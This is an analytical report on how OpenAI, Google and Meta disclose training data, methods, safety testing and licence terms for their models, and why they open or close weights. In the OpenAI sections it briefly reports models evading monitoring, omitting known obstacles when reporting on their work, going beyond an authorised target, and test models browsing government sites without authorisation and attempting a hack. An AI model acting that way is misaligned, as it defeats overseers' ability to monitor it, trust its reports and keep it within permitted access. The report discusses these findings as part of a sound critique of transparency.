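| Training | An outline of reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring rules, settings |
| Tests | Results on refusals, attacks, health, deception, monitoring and dangerous abilities | Most of the test questions |
| Intended behaviour | The Model Spec, a long public rulebook | How reliably the model follows it in everyday use |
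| Incidents | A technical report on the Hugging Face attack, shorter accounts of others | Incidents that OpenAI hasn't found or disclosed |

The system card has one sentence on the training data. OpenAI writes that Astra "was trained on diverse datasets and filtered through our data processing pipeline", partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI's earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gave more detail, naming three kinds of source: public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers.

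OpenAI gives more detail only in the summary that European law requires. There it discloses, for instance, that it uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude, and that some of its synthetic data comes from other companies' models, which it doesn't name. This seems slightly inconsistent with its accusation of distillation against Moonshot, though OpenAI may well have had permission. OpenAI also applies the summary to later releases "in the model lifecycle", so it apparently doesn't plan a new one for each update.

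Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI's total computing use can't be calculated without the length of the training run, so readers learn more from the chip count about the company's building programme than about the model.

### Fifty pages on behaviour

Judging by its table of contents, the system card has about one page on data and training, 23 on alignment (whether the model does what people intend) and 28 on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI also includes sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

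Many of these tests are informative. In one, OpenAI had attacking models write prompts to get around Astra's refusals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, to check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar tricks. In another, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

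OpenAI also publishes unflattering results, such as Astra's ability to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at this in some tests and more often omits known obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has much the same layout, with one section on data and training and many on dangerous abilities and safeguards. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that for the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2, OpenAI again mentioned filtering the data to reduce personal information.

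OpenAI's advertising is less careful than its system cards. The company announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, it added a warning to the system card that finding no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI itself chose, ran and graded most of the tests in the card. But it keeps a log of changes, which shows, for example, that it corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding it had misconfigured the test.

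### The Model Spec and the incident reports

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024. Under it, a model given conflicting instructions should follow OpenAI's rules first, then those of the businesses that build on the model, then the user's. It also covers when the model should refuse, how it should handle disputed topics and, more recently, how it should treat teenagers. It includes example conversations with good and bad answers. OpenAI has put the text in the public domain, so competitors can copy it.

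OpenAI publishes some training methods when they concern safety. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, explains how they taught reasoning models to apply written safety rules. They first fine-tuned a model on answers whose reasoning cited the relevant rules. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a second model that could see the rules to score its answers. A competitor could use this method to make a model safer, but it would do little to make the model more capable.

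Incident reports now make up more of what OpenAI publishes, mainly because it has had more incidents. The technical report on the Hugging Face attack came out in August 2026, about six weeks after the break-in, but other accounts took longer. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*, OpenAI acknowledged in September that models under test had browsed US government websites without authorisation and tried to hack one. Gulf News also reported that Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for being slow to report a June intrusion into a public health portal.

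### Caution or revenue?

OpenAI became more secretive, perhaps because its models became more dangerous or because they became valuable. The risks and the revenue grew together for most of this period, so the order of events alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Sutskever made the safety argument four years before GPT-3, and OpenAI acted on it with GPT-2, when it had no customers. This rules out the most cynical commercial reading, that OpenAI invented the argument once it had something to sell. OpenAI has also accepted some costs since then. In September 2026 it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently failed to follow instructions. It did so although Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue ($11.6 billion against $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Gulf News) and it had made an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter. Customers wouldn't have liked an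 unreliable model either, but a company thinking only of the next quarter might have released it.

Caution is a much worse explanation for what OpenAI withholds about its methods. The Astra system card has about twelve pages on how the model can evade monitoring, which a malicious reader might find useful, but it doesn't give the number of parameters. If OpenAI chose what to publish based on danger, it would probably give the number of parameters and withhold those pages. It mostly withholds information that a competitor would want and, in the case of training data, that a copyright plaintiff would want too.

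The commercial explanation also fits the return to open weights better. gpt-oss was far more capable than GPT-3, so if risk were the only consideration, it should have been harder to release. By 2025, DeepSeek and others were giving away good models, so OpenAI gained less by withholding one of its own. The availability of those models also reduced the marginal risk of releasing another, which OpenAI tested carefully. But Altman's remark came within two weeks of R1's release, before any of those tests.

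OpenAI still has not published GPT-4's size. It has replaced the model several times since 2023, so the figure is now of very little use to a competitor, and publishing it was never much of a danger to the public. Neither competition nor safety therefore explains well why OpenAI still withholds it. The reason may be habit, or advice from lawyers who have a dozen copyright cases to defend.

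## What does Google publish?

Google has two lines of language models. Gemini, the larger and more capable line, runs on Google's own computers, and people use it through apps or a paid API. Gemma is a family of smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Google has released new generations of Gemma alongside Gemini since February 2024, while OpenAI has released open-weight language models only occasionally.

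### Gemini 4 and Gemma 4

Google made Gemini 4 Argon available to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). On 10 November it released Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model for long and complex tasks. Carbon costs $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, with prices doubling in December, according to Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供* (2026). Gemma 4 came out on 2 April in four sizes, and Google later added a fifth. The table uses Argon because Google has documented it more fully than Carbon.

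| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Not published | Five sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters |
| Terms | Use through Google's apps and API | Free download under Apache 2.0 |
| Training data | Broad types of source | One sentence on types of source, with a cut-off of January 2025 |
| Method | Type of chip and software, little else | A technical report on architecture and hardware |
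| Safety tests | A 217-page report | A short section without figures |

Google published a report on Gemma 4's design in July, three months after releasing the weights. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) explains, for example, how the models save memory in long conversations. Most layers process only the nearby text, while one layer in six (one in five for the smallest model) processes everything so far. An engineer could copy this design. Gemma users can also read the model's full reasoning trace, whereas Gemini users have seen only a summary since 2025.

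The researchers disclosed much less about training. They used 10,240 of Google's own chips for the largest model but don't say for how long. For data, they list web documents, code, images and audio. Kili Technology, which sells data services to AI developers, points out that Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation without a published number of training tokens. Google reported that the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, was trained on 14 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Without a token count, outsiders can't make the same estimate for Gemma 4. Its 31-billion-parameter model is probably below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, since reaching it would have required about 54 trillion tokens.

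The Gemma Team also says only that Gemma 4's pretraining was similar to Gemma 3's. Google trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation from a larger model, which it didn't name. If it trained Gemma 4 the same way, some of Gemma 4's ability comes from a model that Google keeps closed.

Even companies that distribute Gemma apparently know little about its training data. NVIDIA's page for the 31-billion-parameter model lists Google's method for labelling that data as "Undisclosed".

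Google discloses more about safety for Gemini. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, with sections on outside testing for the first three. It also concludes that the model does not significantly speed up AI research from start to finish, though Google has automated some parts of the work. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz praises the report's length but complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also found that Google switched between two older models in its comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead.

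Google reports "minimal policy violations" by Gemma 4 in tests of subjects such as hate speech and dangerous instructions. It ran the tests without separate safety filters, which is sensible because people will run the model without them. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Google reports no test in which an attacker retrains the model. It also gives no results on biology or hacking, although it says Gemma undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Google promises to monitor how people use the models, but it can't do this when someone runs one privately. The risk from Gemma 4 itself is probably modest because people can already download much stronger models from Chinese developers, an argument Google could have made with numbers.

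### Why two lines?

Google says much more about what Gemma is for than about why Gemini stays closed. It designed Gemma to run on phones and single computers, and Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use* reports that Google aims to offer developers both open and proprietary tools. The Gemma Team write in their report that openness can spread the benefits of AI, but that Google must keep weighing this against malicious use. They promise to share models only when the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks".

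This could justify keeping Carbon closed, since Carbon is very good at finding software flaws. But as with OpenAI's GPT-3, it is a poor reason to withhold older models that free alternatives have overtaken. Google also earns money from Gemini, and small open models bring developers to its tools without replacing Gemini. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma models had passed a billion downloads by August. That doesn't mean a billion users, because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly.

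Google adopted a less restrictive licence for Gemma in 2026. Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own terms, which banned a list of uses and covered models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the change to Apache 2.0, which doesn't ban any particular uses. Farabet and Lacombe told developers that Google had listened to their feedback.

Gemma 4 was about a year behind Gemini on two tests when it came out. Its largest model scored 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 84.3% on the science test GPQA. Google had reported 18.8% and 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. By May 2026, even a cheaper Gemini model apparently scored 40.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, though the test settings may have differed.

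The gap is smaller in ordinary conversation. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers, the largest Gemma 4 model was rated 1451 in June 2026, and the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was rated 1508. Under the Elo formula that such ratings use, a 57-point gap gives the weaker model about a 42% chance of winning. So a person who wants help with a letter may hardly notice the difference, though a scientist with a hard problem probably will.

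### From the Transformer to the leaked memo

Google used to publish far more of its best work. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* described the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and Google also released code for it. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design.

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 and published a paper about it in January 2022. The paper gave the number of parameters (137 billion) and described the training. Google did not release the model, though in August 2022 it began letting small groups try it in limited demonstrations. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff the company must move more conservatively than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Google's own chatbot, Bard, opened to the public in March 2023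 and used a smaller version of LaMDA. Although the public could now use Google's models, Google disclosed less and less over the next few years about how it built them.

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, by the Google engineer Luke Sernau. He argued that volunteers were improving Meta's leaked Llama model within weeks for very little money, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was nearly as good. He wanted Google to work with the open-source community and publish small models itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that the memo was genuine but he disagreed with it.

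Google released the first Gemma models nine months later, though it hasn't said that the memo influenced the release. Sernau was right that small open models would improve quickly, but he underestimated how many people would pay for the best model available, even when it was only months ahead.

### Stricter publication rules at DeepMind

Google also changed its rules for researchers. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told staff in February 2023 to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products.

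In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, reported that the company had tightened its rules for publishing research. The researchers said that generative AI papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and that authors had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. Another said the company had stopped a paper that would have made Gemini look worse than its competitors. According to the newspaper, DeepMind had also delayed a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival.

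Google DeepMind replied that it produced hundreds of papers a year and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

The researchers were anonymous, so outsiders can't check individual cases. A six-month delay for competitive reasons is fairly easy to defend, since the company paid for the work and other developers may well have found the same method by then. Blocking unflattering results is much worse, because it gives readers too favourable a picture of the company's models, even if the company publishes hundreds of other papers.

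### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, calling it the most capable model it had made. Paying subscribers and developers could use it immediately, and all users of the free Gemini app got access within days. Tulsee Doshi, who managed the Gemini models, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety. She said Google had not published a card because the release was "experimental", and that it would publish one when the model became generally available.

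Google published the Gemini 2.5 model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, Google (2025) described in general terms how it filtered the data and promised a technical report once the model left preview. Critics complained that the card contained too little about dangerous abilities to show whether the model was safe. Google published the full technical report on 17 June, twelve weeks after the release.

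Critics accused Google of breaking two promises. Google had agreed with the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public models more powerful than the existing frontier. It also signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 on testing models and being open about the results. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

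The Seoul text lets companies withhold some information and sets no deadline for a model card, so a breach is hard to prove. The White House promise is clearer. Calling a model experimental means little when anyone with a free account can use it, and the people most at risk from a fault were already using it in March.

Google has done better since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its documentation, lists the date Google last updated each card. If that date is the same as the model's release date, the card must have existed by then.

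| Model | First outside use | General release | Date on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 17 June 2025 | First version 16 April 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Preview from the same day | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Preview from the same day | 19 February 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, cyber defenders only | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 |

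Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) while the model was still in preview. In it, Google also promised more information on training data than it gave in earlier cards.

Argon had a model card by the time Google released it to the public. For the previous 13 days, Google had limited Argon to trusted defenders in its Fairwind programme because of the model's hacking abilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. It isn't clear whether those first users had a card. Google introduced Carbon the same way on 28 October, and Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* noted at the time that the company hadn't published full technical documentation. Google did announce some safety results, such as a fall of almost 80% in alerts about serious misbehaviour during coding work, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*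 (2026). But its index still had no card for Carbon as of 5 November at the earliest, more than a week after the defenders got access.

A model card published on time can still contain little information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for details of data processing and hardware. Google based 3.7 on 3.6, and 3.6 on 3.5, so readers may have to consult several older documents to learn how it made the newest model.

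Google has sometimes disclosed more when the law required it. One question in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was which Google products had supplied user data for training Gemini 2.5. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google answered with a general description of its data and got no point. In the summary that European law required for Gemini 3 Pro, Google named chats with Gemini Apps as a source of user data.

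### How much energy does a prompt use?

Google can be very precise about a figure it wants people to know. In August 2025, Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They estimated that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and produced 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. Google compared the electricity use to watching television for less than nine seconds.

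| Source of energy use | Watt-hours per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for demand | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |

This estimate was more thorough than most earlier ones. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues also reported that the energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

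But Google left out training, as well as image and video generation. It also didn't publish the average energy per prompt or the number of prompts, which a reader would need to work out Gemini's total energy use. The average can be much higher than the median. If nine short prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long research task uses 10, the median is still 0.24, but the average is about 1.2, five times as much.

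Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, told The Verge that Google was hiding critical information. The paper's water figure included the water data centres use for cooling but not the water power stations use to generate their electricity, which can be a large share of the total. Its carbon figure took account of Google's clean energy purchases, so it was lower than a figure based on the emissions of local power grids. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the energy use of computing, called the published figures the tip of the iceberg.

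These omissions make the result much less useful, though some are understandable in a paper about answering prompts. A company's total electricity use can rise even as each prompt uses less, and Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Google could also have included training, as the French developer Mistral had done for one of its models a month earlier.

### Withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio

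In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her, with links that did not support it. She had never faced such an accusation. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. It said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions, and that developers could still use it through the API.

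Google could have closed the API as well, but the copies that people had already downloaded could still produce the same false story.

Under its earlier terms for Gemma, Google reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if someone broke them. It had no practical way to restrict a copy on a private computer, but it could have sued over a breach. It gave up most of that legal power with Gemma 4, because the copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its few conditions.

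## Why did Meta open its models, close them and open them again?

Meta has changed its policy on weights more often than OpenAI or Google. It published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and released a version of that model for download six months later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly explained most of these decisions, so readers can compare his reasons with what the company did.

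| Model | Released | Weights | Terms | Meta's strongest announced model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | Approved researchers only, until they leaked | No commercial use | Yes |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open | Free, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Open | Much the same | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open | Much the same | No, Meta had also announced Behemoth |
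| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Meta's own products, plus a private API preview | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Paid API and subscriptions | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open | Muse Model License | No |

### From a leak to a policy

Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The weights leaked about a week later, when someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later wrote to Zuckerberg to ask why Meta hadn't done more to prevent the leak.

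The leak also helped Meta. Within weeks, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions. Luke Sernau, the Google engineer whose memo leaked that May, called Meta the one clear winner because so many people were improving its model for free.

Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. Under its licence, companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release had to ask Meta for permission to use it. Only a handful of companies were that big, and most of them competed with Meta. The licence also barred users from training other language models on Llama 2's output. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told The Verge that such limits balanced the benefits of sharing against the possible costs to Meta's business (excerpted in SoylentNews' *Meta's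 AI research head wants open source licensing to change*).

### The 2024 argument and its condition

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open weights in a July 2024 letter published with Llama 3.1. He wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He expected that if Llama became the industry standard, outsiders would build tools for it that Meta could use too. He also thought open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

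Zuckerberg's central commercial claim was that Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, quotes him as writing that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". This was a good argument in 2024, when Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising, but it no longer holds if Meta starts to sell access.

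Zuckerberg seems to have known this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that the economics of openness would get trickier if the model became the product. He also said he hadn't committed to releasing everything, and that releasing a model might be irresponsible if what models could do changed enough.

Llama became something like a standard for a while. Zuckerberg said in March 2025 that people had downloaded it a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.

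### Llama 4 and the 2025 letter

Llama 4's release went badly. Meta advertised a high ranking on a site where people compare chatbots' answers, but it had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked far lower. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics also accused Meta of including benchmark answers in its training data. Meta denied training on test questions. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different tests.

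Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which it had announced as a teacher for the smaller ones. In June 2025 the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The New York Times reported in July that Wang and other senior staff had discussed abandoning Behemoth, which had performed poorly in internal tests, in favor of a closed model. Meta replied that its position on open source hadn't changed.

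On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", his term for a very capable AI that works for an individual. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of new safety concerns. On a call with investors the same day, he added that some models were getting too big for most people to run, so sharing them might mainly help competitors.

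The letter therefore gives only half of his thinking at the time. The commercial worry was also new, since a year earlier he had argued that publishing a model wouldn't give away much of an advantage. By December, Bloomberg had reported that Meta's next model, code-named Avocado, might be a closed one that Meta could sell access to. Avocado apparently became Muse Spark.

### Did biological risk keep Muse Spark closed?

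When Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, outsiders could use it only in Meta's products or, if Meta selected them, through a private API preview. Fortune pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, so he presented the closure as a decision about one model.

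Wang gave the safety explanation at a Bloomberg conference in June. ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp* quotes him as saying that Muse Spark "triggered some high-risk areas" early in training, especially in biology. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports that he added that a company has many ways to reduce such risks in a product, but that reducing them is much harder with open weights.

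Meta's documents support him on the facts. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a version of the model that reasons for longer, restates the original finding. Without safeguards, Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark was high-risk in chemistry and biology. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. For the longer-reasoning version, Meta based that rating on the model being used as a chat interface inside Meta AI.

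In April, Meta said it protected Muse Spark by filtering the training data, training the model for safety and putting guardrails in the product. It also monitors live traffic for problems. A downloaded copy would lose most of this protection, so under its safety framework Meta had a real reason to hold back the weights at the time.

"Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "dangerous", though, and it doesn't show that the tests determined Meta's decision. Meta's leaders had been discussing a closed model for nine months, so the tests may have confirmed a choice that Meta was already inclined to make.

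Cost is the better of two commercial explanations for why Meta closed its models. Observer puts Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion to $145 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, and investors wanted to see a return on it. The other explanation comes from Thomas Randall, an analyst quoted by ABP Live, who said that Meta needed a reliable proprietary model of its own because the companies supplying frontier models will change a lot. That explains why Meta built Muse Spark but not why it withheld the weights, since it would still have owned the model if it had published them.

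It is less clear that Meta was protecting a technical lead. Wang said in June that Muse Spark was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models". But it was much better than Llama 4, and competitors such as Moonshot could have built on it for free.

The safety explanation gets harder to defend after that. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) found that without safeguards the new version might be high-risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. Meta again judged that its safeguards reduced the risk, and released the version as a closed model. A month later it promised to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If Meta had closed Muse Spark purely because of what testers found in the model without safeguards, the July results were a reason to keep it closed for longer.

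### "The Future is for Everyone"

Zuckerberg announced the return to open weights in an essay on 10 August 2026. He argued that AI becomes most dangerous when a few companies, governments or other institutions control it. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he also warned of control by "AI itself". He wrote that most other labs build AI for institutions, so their success would shift power away from individuals. According to Axios, he also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign developers get ahead.

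Since the 2024 letter, his argument had shifted from the benefits of openness for Meta to its benefits for the balance of power. This is a stronger public case because it doesn't depend on how Meta earns its money. But it also implies more openness than Meta was willing to accept. If concentrated control is the greatest danger, the most capable models are the most important ones to open, and Meta has kept those closed since April.

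The essay partly avoids this problem by promising everyone free or affordable access to Meta's tools, which Meta can provide without releasing weights. More people can benefit from a phone app than from weights, because few can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, runs on a virtual machine in the company's cloud. If Meta withdraws the agent or changes how it behaves, users can't keep the old version.

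Daly objects in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, regulate dangerous uses or make companies liable for harm. The objection seems right, and none of these measures would stop Meta from publishing weights that pass an audit.

Meta had more practical reasons to return to open weights in August. Chinese models had become the first choice for many developers who wanted open weights, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) suggests that Meta is betting on open models to attract developers and shape standards. Developers had also lost interest in Meta. The head of one AI start-up, quoted by ABP Live, called Muse Spark a "yawn" in the AI community, largely because so few people could access it.

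A shortage of chips is another reason to publish weights, but it applies much less to Meta, which is aiming for more than 1.3 million AI chips. An expert quoted by Scientific American says that Chinese labs short of computing power gain when their models are hosted by other companies, which supply the machines. Meta had more to gain politically, because Zuckerberg used the essay to ask for looser rules on training data and distillation, and a company that gives away a strong American model is in a better position to ask for them.

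Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. The model card, as copied in arpecious's *Optime 30B*, describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. Meta was thus giving away a small model derived from its closed one, much as Google may do with Gemma.

### What did Meta change before publishing the weights?

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer, and handles images and audio as well as text. According to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), Meta claims the model rivals and sometimes beats the leading Chinese open models.

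The downloadable model differs from every model Meta sells. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, explains that the model builds on the August version, 1.2, and shares a base model with the newer 1.3. Meta then added safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without a hosted model's guardrails. The weights behind Meta's own API remain closed, as Mixpeek notes.

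The extra training should help against the most common kind of misuse, in which someone downloads the model and asks it for something dangerous. It should help much less against people who alter the model. On the day of the release, the PyTorch team announced that its TorchTitan software could fine-tune Muse Spark Open and train it further with reinforcement learning. Honest developers need such tools, but people can also use them to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

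Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". It isn't clear whether that report has appeared.

A late report matters most for this release, because readers need to know how a model family that might have been high-risk in two fields in July became safe enough to download in October. Meta may have a good answer. Perhaps it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, or retrained the model as an attacker would and found that it improved very little. Outsiders could judge this only if Meta published the experiments, including the budget and data it gave the testers.

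Meta discloses little about the training data in its announcements. The PyTorch team mentions "real developer workflows", such as debugging sessions and edits across many files, without explaining where Meta got them. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which European law requires, names the model only as Muse Spark. Meta updated this version of the summary on 8 July, before it released Muse Spark 1.2, so it may not cover all the data used to train the open model.

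### The Muse licence

Meta says the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The main restriction applies to companies that sell access to the model.

| Licence | Who needs a separate agreement? | May users train other models with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Only other Llama models |
| Llama 3.2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Yes, but the new model's name must start with "Llama" |
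| Muse Model License | Businesses with over $20 million in yearly revenue, before they sell access to the model | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Yes |

The Llama limit applied to a few very large companies however they used the model, while the Muse limit applies to far more companies but only to one kind of business. A hospital group with $2 billion in revenue can apparently run Muse Spark Open for its own doctors without asking Meta, while a hosting company with $25 million has to negotiate. Financial Express reports that the revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so a large cloud company can't avoid the limit by setting up a small subsidiary. The limit also covers selling "derivative outputs" through an API, which could be read to include software companies that build a product on the model and sell its answers.

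Under the Llama licence, a hosting company such as Together AI could sell the model without paying Meta. Meta had no API business worth protecting then, but a host with the same weights could now undercut it. The new licence lets Meta set conditions or ask for a share. Meta named seven hosting platforms on the first day, so it evidently wants other companies to host the model, but on terms it has agreed to.

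Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also requires a separate agreement for some commercial use. Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3, most at the same price as Moonshot. Open weights normally let hosts compete on price, so the licence terms may be keeping prices up, but so could the cost of running such a large model.

The Llama licences also had conditions on names and uses. The Llama 3.2 licence granted a free, worldwide right to use, change and redistribute the model, but anyone who built a product on it had to display "Built with Llama". A separate policy banned uses such as weapons development, military work and running critical infrastructure. Meta also did not license the image-processing models to people or companies based in the EU. Meta could waive these rules, and in November 2024 it let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

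Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, which has none of these conditions. The licence requires people who redistribute a model to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the open-technology group OpenUK, who called Apache 2.0 a true open-source licence, unlike Llama's. She added that the model isn't fully open source, because Meta did not release the training data and code.

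Meta gave its least restrictive licence to a small model that few people would pay for, and put commercial limits on the larger model, which competes with its paid service.

### Which models does Meta open?

Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta announced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it keeps closed. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta calls them its most capable models to date and promises their full safety report "soon" as well.

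Meta now sells access to its models, though Zuckerberg said in 2024 that it didn't need to. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million received, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, and Muse Wonder Full comes with coding subscriptions at $50 or $200 a month. The Muse agent launched in September with plans at $20 and $100. It carries no advertising, and Wang told Axios that the subscriptions help cover the cost of computing. These sales are probably tiny beside Meta's advertising revenue, but they give Meta the same reason to withhold its best weights that OpenAI has.

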